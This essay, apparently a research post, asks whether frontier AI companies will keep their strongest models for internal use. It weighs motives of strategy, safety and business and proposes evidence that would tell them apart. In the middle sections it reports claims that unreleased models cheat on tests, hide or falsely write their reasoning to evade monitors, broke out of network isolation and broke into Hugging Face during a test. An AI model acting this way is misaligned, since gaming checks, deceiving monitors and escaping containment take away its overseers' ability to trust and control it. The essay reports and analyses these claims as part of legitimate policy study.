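Investors will sometimes pay for AI research without seeing a product. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep every earlier system to itself. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion. Anthropic, which had products to sell and published a long account of its business, raised more than 25 times as much in its public offering.

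### Why companies may stay open

The essay also lists objections to the argument, but treats none of them as fatal. A company might need to learn from its customers' conversations to train strong models. Foreign spies would probably discover the project anyway, so a government would have less reason to keep it covert. A large workforce would know about the project, satellites can photograph the data centres, and raising money is easier in public.

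The objection about money has become stronger since 2025. Anthropic's record share sale covered only a small part of its computing commitments, so it will need large revenues, more investment or both. Shareholders could not outvote its founders to force a model's release, but they could sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money again.

One commenter on the essay expected AI to improve steadily, without a sudden jump. Strong competition would also make a hidden lead less valuable, because cheap models could do much of what expensive ones do. A smarter model is also not always much more useful. If only one or two companies could make a major breakthrough, governments might be able to police them fairly easily. The commenter thought the evidence so far counted against secrecy.

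The author replied that progress could be steady inside a company and look sudden outside it. If a company that releases a model every six months doubles its rate of improvement, each release will be twice as big an advance as before. This answers the objection about sudden jumps, but not the one about competition. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 at computer tasks. A company with a hidden model might have a larger lead, but it could not assume that rivals would stay behind for long.

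A company may also reveal more as the danger grows, because it wants its rivals to accept limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the perplexity figures OpenAI published in November as data developers usually treat as trade secrets. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki warned that AI might improve training methods too quickly for safety research to keep up, as early as 2027. He wanted developers to agree on tests and transparency standards by the time they first used such AI, which could be well before they released it.

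The risk of an uncontrolled research stage therefore gave OpenAI a reason to disclose more, though the figures also helped its reputation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

A leader could use proof of its progress to ask a rival to stand aside. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether another company met those conditions, so a leader would be unwise to rely on this promise.

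### The debate over unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that employees at the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. More than two dozen unnamed sources described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some people in the debate wanted to stop training new models altogether.

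The sources blamed two problems in particular. Developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to cheat. Developers also read a model's written reasoning to detect bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a possible compromise in which outsiders would use the strongest systems only through products for business, science and mathematics.

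Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that neither company had formally decided to stop releasing models.

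With so many sources, Axios was probably right that the debate was happening, and neither company denied it in the replies Mills quotes. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources work at each company, or how many have used the models. Anthropic alone has thousands of employees, so two dozen people cannot show how common these fears are. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter.

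Other evidence supports parts of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic had stronger models than it had released, although its average release gap in 2026 was only about two to four months. According to unwire.hk, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an internal research model had broken through its network isolation. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and now keeps the training environments for its frontier models separate from the internet. Some employees still believe that the newest models can never be safe to release, but none of this evidence proves it.

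The companies have kept these models only partly secret. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently still want recognition for what their internal models can do.

The reaction to the Axios report shows why a company might prefer to say less. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes two Democratic politicians, one of whom wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Anthropic's shares also fell below their offering price in early trading that day, though the report may not have caused the drop.

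### When safety and strategy look alike

A company may withhold a model because it fears what the model might do or because it wants to be the only one using it. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which copies people's voices, in late 2022 but did not present it to the public until early 2024. Stix and colleagues count this as a long internal deployment but also praise OpenAI for using the time for safety research.

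The 2025 essay anticipated that a company might use safety as an excuse for having released nothing lately, saying that its model cheated too much and needed more work. Axios' sources described this kind of cheating, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the excuse would be believable and might well be true.

Anthropic's reply suggests a way to check whether a company is mainly worried about safety. If a model is still dangerous when only the company can use it, the company should restrict its own use too. OpenAI did so when it stopped training and evaluation for 11 days. A company that called a model too dangerous for customers but used thousands of copies to develop its successor would be harder to believe. It might say it needed the model for safety research, but an outside evaluator could check how much of the computing power went to that research.

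### What would distinguish the explanations

The table sets out what each motive would probably lead a company to do.

| Observation | Mainly strategy | Mainly safety | Ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gap in months | Keeps widening | Widens, then narrows as safeguards improve | Stays short |
| Internal use of a withheld model | Grows | Stays limited | Grows until release |
| Published scores | Become rarer | Continue, including bad results | Continue, mostly good results |
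| Product revenue and research computing | Revenue falls while research computing rises | Both grow more slowly | Both rise |
| Outside evaluators | Lose access | Keep or gain access | Get brief access before launches |

Observers should measure the release gap in months as well as index points. If a company always releases its models three months after finishing them, the gap is 3.75 points when its models improve by 15 points a year and 7.5 points when they improve by 30. The gap in points doubles even though the company is no more secretive.

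A company publishing fewer test scores is also ambiguous evidence of concealment, because developers abandon tests that have become too easy. It would be more suspicious if a company stopped publishing scores on tests that still separated strong models from weak ones, especially if it kept running those tests internally.

Revenue may fall because a competitor has a better product, so it must be compared with the company's research spending. Anthropic's quarterly reports should help, since listed companies normally report research spending separately from the cost of serving customers. If revenue fell while research costs rose, that would suggest that Anthropic valued its models more for research than for sale. This could happen without any desire for secrecy, as the example with 100 units of computing power shows.

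The most useful evidence would be a record of which models a company's staff and AI agents were running, on how many chips, and for what purpose, but probably only evaluators embedded in the company could see it.
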